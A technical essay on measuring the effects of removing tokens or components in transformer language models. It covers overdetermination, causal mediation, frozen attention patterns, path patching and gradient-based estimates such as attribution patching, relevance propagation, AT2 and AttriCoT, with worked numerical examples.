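Suppose two soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. He would still have died if either shot were removed, so a test that removes one shot at a time finds that neither shot caused his death. But the shots did kill him, and nothing distinguishes one from the other, so it seems arbitrary to blame only one and absurd to blame neither. Mueller calls such cases overdetermination and argues that methods based on counterfactual interventions will systematically miss these causes.

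Kadem and Zheng hold that importance belongs to the combination of inputs, so credit doesn't have to be divided among them. For the toy head, though, this account leaves out the fact that each token supplied half of the output in the intact run.

Now suppose the second soldier has orders to fire only if the first one misses. The first shot kills the prisoner, so the second soldier never fires. The prisoner would still have died without the first shot, but here most people would say that only the first soldier killed him. Like the second soldier, a backup that acts only after a removal didn't produce the original result, though it explains why the removal had little effect.

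The same situation can arise in a softmax. Let A and B both have the value 1, with weights of 0.999 and just under 0.001, and let C have the value 0 and a weight a thousand times smaller than B's. Masking A gives B nearly all the weight, so the output hardly changes. The leave-one-out effects of A and B are both close to zero and their Shapley values are both close to 0.5, as they were when A and B shared the weight equally. No set of removals in this head produces outputs that distinguish the two cases. The contributions $a_jv_j$ from the intact run do distinguish them, because here they are 0.999 for A and about 0.001 for B.

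The two cases differ in degree, because B could hold any weight in between. Later components' responses also differ in degree, and most were gradual in Ahmad and colleagues' tests.

It can be reasonable to report only the leave-one-out effect. It shows what the model does without an input, and another researcher can check it by repeating the run. Assigning credit to inputs requires further choices about baselines, units and whether holding attention weight counts as a contribution. Someone who wants to know whether one passage can be cut from a prompt doesn't need to make those choices. Mueller similarly allows that for pruning or editing a model, it may be enough to consider only components that directly affect its output. Edin and colleagues also say that the choice between single and joint effects depends on the causal question.

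Leave-one-out effects are a weaker guide when the user wants to cut more than one input. If two passages each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, deleting both may still destroy the answer, so the relevant measure is the joint effect of everything the user plans to delete. Single removals are also inadequate for establishing which passages the model used. Better evidence combines a joint removal, which shows that the group mattered, with each passage's contribution in the intact run, which shows whether it was already supplying content or was only available as a replacement.

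## Measuring each channel separately

Comparing a removal run with an unmodified run measures only the total effect. To find out how much of that effect comes from lost content, redistributed attention weight and changes in later computation, an experimenter needs extra runs in which some parts of the model keep their values from the unmodified run.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, splits the effect of a cause by the route it takes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Their example is a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the illness, so aspirin is a mediator of the drug's effect. The drug's direct effect is the change it would cause if patients took no more aspirin than before. Its indirect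 effect is the change the extra aspirin would cause without the drug.

In a removal experiment, the removal takes the place of the drug. The mediator can be any internal quantity that responds to it, such as the attention weights in a later layer. Let $f(x,m)$ be the measured output for the intact prompt $x$ with the mediator at its original value $m$. Let $x'$ be the prompt without the token, and $m'$ the mediator's value in that run. Then

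$$\text{total}=f(x',m')-f(x,m),$$
$$\text{direct}=f(x',m)-f(x,m),$$
$$\text{indirect}=f(x,m')-f(x,m).$$

The total effect is the leave-one-out effect. Measuring the direct effect requires a run that removes the token but keeps the mediator at its original value. Measuring the indirect effect requires a run that keeps the token but sets the mediator to the value it takes when the token is removed.

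A direct effect depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's direct effect on the output by holding everything after that layer fixed. If an experimenter freezes only the attention weights in later layers, the direct effect still includes the responses of MLPs and normalisation. The same distinction applies to one component's effect on another. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains that changing the earlier component's output everywhere gives its total effect on the later one, while changing only the connection between them gives the direct effect.

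When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" as the next word to that of "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1, an increase of about 93 times its original value. They then used neurons and attention heads as mediators. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which the definitions don't guarantee. This surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

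### Running a removal in stages

The following runs separate the channels when the experimenter masks a token in one layer:

1. Run the unmodified prompt and save the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the outputs of all heads and MLPs.
2. Mask the token and let everything respond. This gives the total effect.
3. Zero the token's value instead, which keeps that layer's weights at their original values. Comparing this run with the masking run isolates redistribution in that layer.
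4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the saved attention weights in all later layers. These are the frozen patterns.
5. Freeze the saved normalisation factors as well, and then the outputs of particular heads or MLPs, one group at a time.

These results should be used only after copying the saved values back into the unmodified run as a check. If the output changes by more than rounding error, the code is wrong.

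The experimenter should freeze attention patterns only in the layers after the removal, because copying the original weights into the masked layer would restore the removed token's weight and undo the mask. Masking the token in every layer therefore conflicts with freezing, since the saved patterns include a weight for it in every layer. One solution is to keep the saved weights and zero the token's value in every layer. The experimenter should then report the result as the effect of value zeroing with frozen patterns.

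Deleting the token causes a more basic problem, because the saved attention patterns still contain a row and a column for it. Masking it in all layers avoids this and differs from deletion only in the position numbers.

### A two-layer example

In the earlier three-token example, a head gives tokens A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its output $h$ is 1.4. Masking A lowers $h$ to 0.5, and zeroing A's value lowers it to 0.2.

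Now suppose a head in a second layer reads $h$ and one rival token. The first has both a score and a value equal to $h$, while the rival has a score and a value of 0. The second head therefore gives $h$ a weight of

$$w=\frac{e^h}{e^h+1}$$

and outputs $wh$. In the unmodified run the output is $0.802\times1.4=1.123$. With A masked it is $0.622\times0.5=0.311$, so the total effect is −0.812. Three further runs are needed to split it.

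| Run | $h$ | Second-layer weight $w$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.4 | 0.802 | 1.123 |
| A's value zeroed, second layer frozen | 0.2 | 0.802 | 0.160 |
| A masked, second layer frozen | 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.401 |
| A's value zeroed, second layer free | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.110 |
| A masked, second layer free | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.311 |

Zeroing A's value with the weights in both layers frozen lowers $h$ by 1.2 and the output by $0.802\times1.2$, so lost content accounts for −0.963. Recomputing the first layer's weights without A then turns value zeroing into masking. This raises $h$ from 0.2 to 0.5 and adds $0.802\times0.3$ to the output, so first-layer redistribution accounts for +0.241. Finally, recomputing the second layer's weights lowers the weight on $h$ by 0.180 while $h$ is 0.5, so second-layer reweighting accounts for −0.090. The three parts sum to −0.812.

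The last two steps could equally come in the other order. If the second layer responds first after A's value is zeroed, its weight on $h$ falls from 0.802 to 0.550 while $h$ is only 0.2, so reweighting now contributes −0.050. When the first layer then responds, the output rises from 0.110 to 0.311, so redistribution contributes +0.201. The total change is still −0.812.

Both splits are correct. Comparing ordinary masking with ordinary value zeroing gives +0.201 for redistribution, and freezing the later attention patterns gives +0.241. Any report of these figures must therefore state which parts of the model were allowed to change in response.

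Lost content counts for −0.963 both times because it comes first in each. Starting with redistribution would require B and C to have their new weights of 0.75 and 0.25 while A still had 0.6. Those weights sum to 1.6, but softmax weights must sum to 1.

### Why the order matters

The second head multiplies $w$ by $h$, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Lowering $w$ by 0.180 lowers the output by 0.252 when $h$ is 1.4 and by 0.090 when $h$ is 0.5.

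Take masking A as the removal and $w$ as the mediator. The direct effect is $0.401-1.123=-0.722$. For the indirect effect, we keep $h$ at 1.4 but use the weight from the masked run, 0.622. The output is then 0.871, so the indirect effect is −0.252. The two sum to −0.974, which overshoots the total effect by 0.162. That remainder is the interaction:

$$\text{total}-\text{direct}-\text{indirect}=f(x,m)-f(x',m)-f(x,m')+f(x',m').$$

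In this example, it equals the product of the two changes, $(-0.9)\times(-0.180)$.

Any split of the total effect into two parts must include the interaction in one or both of them. The stepwise calculation adds it to reweighting, which gives $-0.252+0.162=-0.090$. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024), which studies how language models understand text, instead includes it in the direct effect by calculating that effect with the mediator already at its new value, which gives $-0.560$ here. The two parts still sum to the total, $-0.560-0.252=-0.812$, but the apparent sizes of the two routes differ from those in the stepwise calculation.

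*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that this interaction term is zero if the later computation is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Otherwise, its largest possible size grows with the change in the component under study, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the later computation. A transformer always has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information around every head and MLP.

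The interaction can be large in real models. Using the sentences about Mary and John, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the output of one of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads with its output on a prompt with unrelated names. This lowered the preference for the correct name by only 0.294. When they instead ran the model on the unrelated names and restored the head's original output, the preference rose by 2.575. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, $0.294-2.575=-2.281$.

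The order of replacement can even determine whether a group of heads looks helpful or harmful. The known circuit for this task has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 lowered the preference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the researchers had already replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads.

With two channels, it is easy to run both orders and report both results. The number of orders grows quickly, from 6 for three channels to 120 for five. Averaging each channel's effect over all orders gives its Shapley value, but the average doesn't show how the channels interact, so a report should also state the range.

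### Studies with frozen patterns

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes two ways of removing an attention head. Full ablation replaces the head's output with zeros and recomputes everything after it. Pattern-preserving ablation does the same but fixes every attention pattern to the one recorded in the unmodified run. Later heads therefore attend to the same positions with the same weights, and only the value vectors change. If the model has MLPs, their outputs can still change. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that depends on changes in later attention patterns.

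Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) report in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* that both methods gave similar results. They removed heads one at a time from GPT-2 models with one or two layers and Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, and measured how well each model's predictions matched human reading times.

This is weak evidence that frozen patterns make little difference in general. In a one-layer model there are no later attention patterns, so the two methods must agree exactly. The same is true for every head in the last layer of a larger model, including half the heads in a two-layer model. None of the correlations between a head's type and the effect of removing it remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and two methods can easily agree when neither finds a clear effect. Aoyama and Wilcox also removed heads rather than tokens, and they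 give no figures for the comparison.

Freezing attention patterns made a clear difference on Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" prompt, so experimenters have to test whether it matters for each model and task.

An experimenter can also test where a head attends separately from what it copies. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) tests the first by changing the query, and the second by replacing the value contribution while holding the keys and attention weights fixed. In each of the eight combinations of model and token it examined, the same head had the largest effect in both tests, but that head did not always have the largest attention weight.

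### Freezing the normalisation

Rescaling after a removal can help or hurt. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four selected entries of each vector to zero before every full-attention layer. It compared ordinary normalisation with a version that kept the divisor from just before the deletion, so the deletion did not rescale the remaining entries at that point.

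The table gives the average scores on four tests of finding information in text.

| Model | Intact | Entries zeroed, ordinary normalisation | Entries zeroed, frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9 | 4.5 | 15.2 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1 | 28.9 | 22.3 |

Freezing the divisor undid almost half of the damage in the smaller model but increased the damage in the larger one. In the larger model, the effect also varied by test. Freezing raised the score on one question-answering test from 11.7 to 21.1 but lowered the score on an information-extraction test from 41.4 to 19.5. The average effect of rescaling in one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another.

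"Frozen" can also mean two things here. The divisor in this study came from the current run, just before each deletion, so in later layers it already reflected earlier deletions. A divisor saved from the unmodified run would block those effects too.

Rushing and Nanda divided up the compensation after a removal without freezing anything, by comparing the direct contribution of every later component in the two runs:

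$$\text{self-repair}=\sum_h\Delta\text{DE}_h+\sum_m\Delta\text{DE}_m+\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{norm}}.$$

The sums cover the later heads $h$ and MLPs $m$, and the last term is the remainder, attributed to the final normalisation. This decomposition needs only two runs, and its terms always add up to the total change. It shows which contributions changed, but not why. If an MLP's contribution rises because an earlier head changed its output, the whole rise is counted under the MLP. Finding the cause requires a run that freezes the head.

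### Following a single path

Freezing all attention patterns blocks many responses at once, whereas path patching changes only what passes along chosen routes. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) run a model on a reference text and a counterfactual one. They write the model as a graph and duplicate any part whose output goes to several places, until every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. They can then give the counterfactual text to the chosen routes and the reference text to the rest.

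For a removal, the counterfactual is the prompt without the token. In the two-layer example, $h$ affects the output through its score and through its value. Sending the masked version of $h$ only to the score changes the output by −0.252, and sending it only to the value changes the output by −0.722. These are the indirect and direct effects calculated above, so path patching leaves the same interaction of 0.162.

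Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the method on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. If "Nathan" has appeared in the text, a later "N" makes the model predict "athan". They started with the simple hypotheses that, in a two-layer model without MLPs, the value and the query each depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. To test each hypothesis, they fed random text into the routes that should not matter if it were true and measured the change in the model's loss, its error at predicting the next token.

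On their scale, 100 per cent means that the loss never changed, and zero means that it was no better than with random text fed into every route through the induction heads. The value claim scored 64.1 per cent, the query claim 48.7 and the key claim 53.3. Testing all three together gave 28.2. They then allowed all the first-layer heads to pass on the token at the relevant position. This raised the value score to 86.2 and the query score to 72.6, but the key score only to 55.8, which suggested that the key also used information from further back.

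The unexplained shares are not additive either. In the first tests they were 35.9, 51.3 and 46.7 per cent, which sum to 133.9 per cent, but the combined test left 71.8 per cent unexplained. Reporting such percentages as shares of one whole would be wrong.

### What a frozen run assumes

A frozen run can combine values that the model would never produce together. In the two-layer example, the second layer gives a weight of 0.802 to an $h$ of 0.2, although the model would normally give it 0.550. No change to the text could create this state, because the same $h$ sets both the score and the value. Statisticians use the term "recanting witness" for a variable that lies both on the route under study and on a route around it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that when there is such a variable, ordinary experiments cannot isolate the effect along the route under study.

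As with other removals, part of the measured effect may come from later layers processing an unfamiliar state. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation or using path patching to keep the model closer to normal operation. Both can help, but they also create mismatches. For example, a frozen divisor no longer matches the scale of the vector it divides.

The total effect of −0.812 is the relevant measure when cutting text from a prompt. The direct effect of −0.722 is how much of that change would remain if the second layer kept attending as before.

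The run with every weight frozen comes closest to measuring what the token originally contributed. In the example, the output is then a weighted sum, and A's term is $0.802\times0.6\times2=0.963$. Zeroing A's value lowers the output by exactly this amount. In a real model, the drop matches the token's contribution only approximately unless the experimenter also freezes the normalisation and accounts for the MLPs, whose nonlinear functions prevent a simple division into terms.

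### A checklist of controls

- **Remove random tokens with equal attention weight.** Choose them so that they hold about the same weight in the same heads and for the same queries. Matching only the number of tokens, as *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) does in a test on image-reading models, leaves the amount of freed weight uncontrolled.
- **Match the layer as well.** *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) compares selected heads with others that receive similar attention, but draws the others from any layer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) matches both layer and attention to the image, and none of its main removal effects disappeared under the stricter control. When testing a connection between tokens, also block other kinds of connection in the same layers, as *Deneb-Vritra* does.
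- **Draw enough controls.** With 20 random sets, even an effect larger than all of them has a p-value of only 1/21, or 0.048. With 250 sets, the lowest possible value is 0.004.
- **Try several replacement values.** Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by removing and by restoring them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the other prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. A close replacement keeps the interaction small, but it can also hide a mechanism that works the same way in both prompts. With swapped names, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26.
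- **Repeat the runs.** Run the unmodified model more than once to measure numerical noise, which affected the robot experiments of Zheng and colleagues. Use many prompts, and report the spread of the effects.
- **Report results at the layer as well as at the output.** Give the change in the head's output, the new weights in the next few layers and the final change. For masking in a single layer, the first figure should match $a_j(m-v_j)$. If it does not, there is an error in the code.
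- **Average both signed and absolute changes.** Signed changes show the direction of the effect but can cancel across prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore average absolute changes in loss when they ask whether a route matters at all.
- **Check the sum.** Add the separate effects and compare them with the total. If they differ, report the interaction or give the results for more than one order.

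## Estimating removal effects without running every removal

Removing the tokens of a 1,024-token prompt one at a time takes 1,024 runs, before any controls or repeats. This is practical for one prompt but not for thousands. Testing a model's internal parts takes far more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of that length in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and each would need a separate run.

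Estimation methods use one or two runs of the model to calculate removal effects that would otherwise take many runs. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the softmax, where removing a token can be a very large change.

### Attention weights and gradients

The estimate that takes the least compute is the attention weight. In the earlier head, tokens A, B and C have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, values of 2, 1 and −1, and an output of 1.4. Ranking the tokens by weight puts B and C in the wrong order, as already shown. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace them back to the input, but it leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs.

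A gradient takes the values into account. Take the earlier gate inside the softmax, which equals 1 in the intact run and 0 when token $j$ is masked. The slope at 1, extended in a straight line to 0, predicts a change of

$$a_j(o-v_j)=(1-a_j)\,\Delta_{\text{mask}}.$$

The prediction is therefore exactly $1-a_j$ times the true effect. That is 90 per cent of the true effect for a token with a weight of 0.1, and 1 per cent for a token with a weight of 0.99. The table compares this prediction with an estimate that holds the weights fixed, which is the same as value zeroing.

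| Token | Estimate with fixed weights | Estimate from gradient | Actual change from masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.20 | −0.36 | −0.90 |
| B | −0.30 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| C | +0.10 | +0.24 | +0.27 |

In this head, the gradient gives the correct sign for every token's removal effect, while the fixed-weight estimate gives the wrong sign for B. The gradient is much less accurate when one token has nearly all the attention weight. If the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, masking A lowers the output by 1.96, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.04. The fixed-weight estimate is exact here because the other two values average zero.

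### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. If $n$ is the original activation, $n'$ its replacement and $\mathcal{L}$ the measured output, the estimated effect is

$$(n'-n)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

One run on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients, so three passes produce an estimate for every part of the model. Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two common reasons it misses important components.

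One source of error is a saturated softmax, where a weight is so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in score barely moves it. The correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after a query or key is replaced, then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. Only the computation after the softmax is still approximated linearly. If a token's score drops by 5 and its weight falls from 0.99 to 0.40, the correction uses the true weight instead of the gradient estimate of 0.94. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes.

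The same idea applies to masking, where the new weights are $a_k/(1-a_j)$. This method gives the exact change in the three-token head, because nothing follows the head, but in a full model it would still only approximate how the later layers respond.

The other problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5 per cent, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true figure. Compensation produces this cancellation, so components with backups are especially easy to miss.

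To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute results. Blocking the layer that compensates reveals the component's direct effect. The average helps find candidates, but it no longer estimates the total effect because it leaves out some of the compensation.

The full method, AtP\*, combines the two corrections. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of runs needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by actual replacement. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives, such as replacing random groups of components, and the corrections reduced the number further. On a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, most of the important attention components that the ordinary method missed were queries and keys, and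 recomputing the softmax recovered many of them. The method was only somewhat less effective when the replacements came from unrelated text.

These tests measured how well the estimates ranked components but did not check whether the estimated sizes were accurate. The true effects were also measured by replacement, which can give different results from deletion. Kramár and colleagues expect the corrections to work with zeros or averages as replacements, but did not test this.

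### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides the output among the parts that produced it instead of computing a slope. If a layer adds up terms, each input receives the share its term supplied. The shares at every layer sum to the original output. In a linear network without constant terms, an input's share equals the drop in output when that input is set to zero.

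Relevance is harder to divide in attention, because each term $a_jv_j$ is a product. CP-LRP treats the attention weight as a constant and assigns all of the term's relevance to the value, so none passes through the softmax. AttnLRP assigns half to the weight and half to the value, then passes the weight's half back to the scores using a linear approximation of the softmax.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both versions with leave-one-out effects in BERT, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of short film-review texts (SST) and longer reviews (IMDB). It removes each token with the attention mask. The table gives the average correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects.

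| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Weights propagated (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Holding the weights fixed more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. When You and colleagues fixed the weights in only some layers, the improvement came mainly from the middle and later ones. Even the best correlation is too low for the scores to replace individual removals.

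### Why ignoring redistribution can help

Fixed weights agree better with masking than the gradient does, even though they ignore the redistribution that masking always causes. Leaving out the redistribution term $a_jm$ is a limited error, and a poor approximation of the softmax can introduce a larger one. In the head with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, for example, the gradient accounts for redistribution but misses almost the whole effect of the main token. In a model with many heads, the gradient will therefore give too little credit to a token in the heads that attend to it most.

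Ignoring redistribution also affects the correlation between estimated and actual changes less than it affects individual estimates. In the three-token table above, the fixed-weight estimates have a correlation of 0.97 with the actual changes, even though the estimate for B has the wrong sign. If redistribution offset the same fraction of every token's contribution, ignoring it would not lower the correlation. Redistribution effects in different heads can also have opposite signs and partly cancel.

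AttnLRP's rule for the softmax has a problem of its own. If $R_{a_j}$ is the relevance that reaches token $j$'s weight, its score receives

$$R_{s_j}=s_j\Big(R_{a_j}-a_j\sum_kR_{a_k}\Big).$$

This rule multiplies by the score itself, although only differences between scores affect the weights. If the scores in the three-token head are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the rule gives them relevances of 0.32, −0.07 and 0. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but the relevances become 2.12, −0.67 and −1.20. Removing a token would have the same effect before and after this shift, because the head behaves identically in both cases.

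You et al. describe two other errors. If all the scores are equal, the softmax still gives every token some weight, and the rule can assign relevance to tokens whose removal would change little. If the scores are large but similar, the slope at those scores may poorly predict the effect of removing one token.

They also show that the rule for products depends on how a calculation is written. For $2\times3\times4=24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. Multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. With either grouping, setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24. CP-LRP doesn't split relevance at either the product $a_jv_j$ or the softmax step, so its advantage on SST can't be attributed to its handling of the softmax alone.

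### Learning how much each head counts

AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns one coefficient for each attention head from removals, instead of approximating the softmax. To score a source, it averages the attention weight the source receives in each head over the tokens of the answer, multiplies each average by that head's coefficient, and sums the results over all heads.

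To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples and made 32 randomly masked versions of each, with half the tokens masked on average. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the changes in the answer's probability. The researchers ran the whole model on each masked version, so the coefficients reflect the average effects of redistribution and later computation, although the score uses only the original weights.

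Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model. After that, attributing a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. The paper mainly compares AT2 with fitting a separate linear model to removals from each example, which needs at least 32 forward passes per example to perform about as well. Compared with 32 passes per example, AT2 takes less total computation, including training, after roughly 2,000 examples.

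The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. AT2 consistently did better than gradients and a plain average of attention over heads, which was particularly poor on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task under test. On questions that require information from two documents, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than selecting passages with 32 removals per question did.

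Random removals have an advantage when either of two passages is enough for the answer. Removing one passage affects the answer in the half of the training runs where the other is also missing, so AT2 can learn to credit both if the model attends to them.

However, each coefficient applies to a whole head, regardless of the content the head passes on. If a head gives the same weight to "not" and to a comma, both receive the same credit from that head. The paper also notes that a model attends to evidence for all the likely next words, so a passage that supports "dog" may receive credit when the model writes "cat". The method's accuracy is therefore an average over many removals, and its estimate for a particular removal can be wrong.

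### Attributing steps of reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and a user may want to know which earlier steps led to a later one. AttriCoT, a method by Wei and colleagues, divides the prompt and the model's output into units, mostly paragraphs of reasoning. It deletes one unit at a time and measures the change in the log-probability of every later unit. Each run covers all of the deleted unit's later effects, so the number of runs grows with the number of units rather than the number of pairs of units.

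To compare methods, they rank the earlier units by importance to a chosen unit. They delete the highest-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on up to 20 per cent, and plot the fall in the chosen unit's log-probability. A larger area under this curve means that deleting the top-ranked units lowered the log-probability more. The table gives the areas for four reasoning models on GSM8K math problems. DS marks a model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

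| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting each unit | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Also deleting random pairs | 232 | 219 | 140 | 168 |
| Sentence masking, original scoring | 183 | 169 | 116 | 99 |
| Sentence masking, simpler scoring | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Attention recomputed in one layer | 107 | 87 | 66 | 58 |
| Asking a larger model, with an example | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |

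Deletion and sentence masking probably don't differ in how they remove text. Sentence masking comes from an earlier method, Thought Anchors, which can either block attention to a sentence or delete it. Wei and colleagues say their version has to match up tokens after the text changes, which suggests that it deletes units too.

The methods differ in how they score the effect. Thought Anchors uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish a unit that supported the later text from one that made it less likely. AttriCoT uses the log-probability of the text the model wrote, which is also what the test measures. The two versions of sentence masking differ only in whether they take a logarithm of the divergence, and this changes the area for Qwen3-8B from 99 to 161.

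The one-layer method, the shortcut described earlier, skips from one layer's MLP directly to the unembedding. It leaves out the later layers, the effects of masking the unit in any other layer, and the changes in other tokens' keys and values.

The gap between 231 and 107 therefore doesn't measure the share of the effect that later computation causes. In the last layer of DS-Llama-8B, there are no later layers to skip, so the method calculates the true effect of masking a unit in that layer, but the area was only 90. By then, other positions could already have copied the unit's content in any earlier layer. The best result, 107, came from a layer about halfway through the model.

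Wei and colleagues also trained the short route to the logits to imitate full runs. This lowered the best area for DS-Llama-8B from 107 to 101, but raised it for DS-Qwen-14B from 87 to 111. Masking a unit in one layer and then running all the later layers normally would better test how much the skipped layers matter.

Also deleting random pairs doubled the number of runs but raised the area by less than 1 per cent in all four models. Reasoning steps may still often replace one another. In a text with 100 units, 100 random pairs cover only 2 per cent of possible pairs, so most pairs of substitutes go untested. The method also fits a linear model, which can't represent an interaction even when the runs contain one.

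### Tests that favour one kind of method

AttriCoT chooses the unit whose deletion does the most damage, and the test begins by deleting that unit, so no other ranking can do better at the first step. The test is fair if the aim is to predict what deletion will do, but the result is weaker evidence that deletion identifies the steps the model used. AttriCoT's advantage also varies with the task. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, sentence masking was slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B, while for DS-Llama-8B AttriCoT scored 277 and sentence masking scored 274.

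A ranking that does better at the first removal may still do poorly as more inputs are removed. You et al. removed tokens from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, then used the difference between the two curves as a score. On SST, ranking by leave-one-out effects scored 0.78, compared with 0.79 for fixed weights and 0.83 for propagated weights. On IMDB, it scored 3.14, compared with 6.75 for fixed weights and 6.36 for propagated weights.

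Selecting tokens by single removals (leave-one-out) therefore produced worse groups than selecting them by the estimates, even though single removals were the standard in the correlation test. Redundant inputs are a plausible reason. If two tokens supply the same decisive fact, leave-one-out ranks both below a token with a small separate effect. A method that credits both would identify the pair whose joint removal destroys the answer, but its scores would correlate poorly with leave-one-out effects.

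You et al. suggest that features are more correlated in the longer IMDB reviews, so the low correlations there may partly reflect the limits of leave-one-out as a standard. On SST, fixed weights do better on correlation, but propagated weights do better on the curves.

Tests based on random subsets, like those for AT2, are less likely to overlook redundancy. But they measure how the model behaves when about half of the sources are missing, which may be unusual. AT2 also learns from the same kind of random removals used in these tests, which gives it an advantage over gradients and average attention. In the tests of attribution patching, a component counts as unimportant if later layers compensate for its replacement, even if it contributed directly in the intact run.

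No single test avoids all these biases. A comparison is more convincing if the best-scoring method also does well under a kind of removal it did not use, such as when a method that ranks passages by deleting them is tested by replacing them with plausible alternatives. Reporting single and joint removals separately also shows whether a method is failing or identifying redundant inputs.

### When to run the removal

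An estimate is enough for narrowing a long list when missing an item would do little harm. Attribution patching suits single heads and neurons, because small components usually behave more linearly. Kramár and colleagues are less confident about using it on whole layers or windows of layers, and recommend ordinary replacement there if the number of runs is manageable. For finding passages across thousands of similar prompts, a method like AT2 can be worth training.

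Researchers usually rank all the candidates with an estimate and then actually remove the top ones. This exposes candidates that the estimate wrongly ranked high, but not important ones that it ranked low. To look for those, Kramár and colleagues replace random subsets of the remaining components and compare the subsets that include a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effects they may have missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is less reliable if components can compensate for one another.

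Running a few dozen random removals and plotting their effects against the estimates is also worthwhile. If the estimates rank the effects correctly but get their sizes wrong, they can still be used to select candidates.

Running the actual removal is necessary when the conclusion depends on the size or sign of a particular effect, when the token holds most of a head's attention weight, or when several inputs will be removed together. With ten passages, removing each one takes only ten runs plus the original, so estimating saves little computation.
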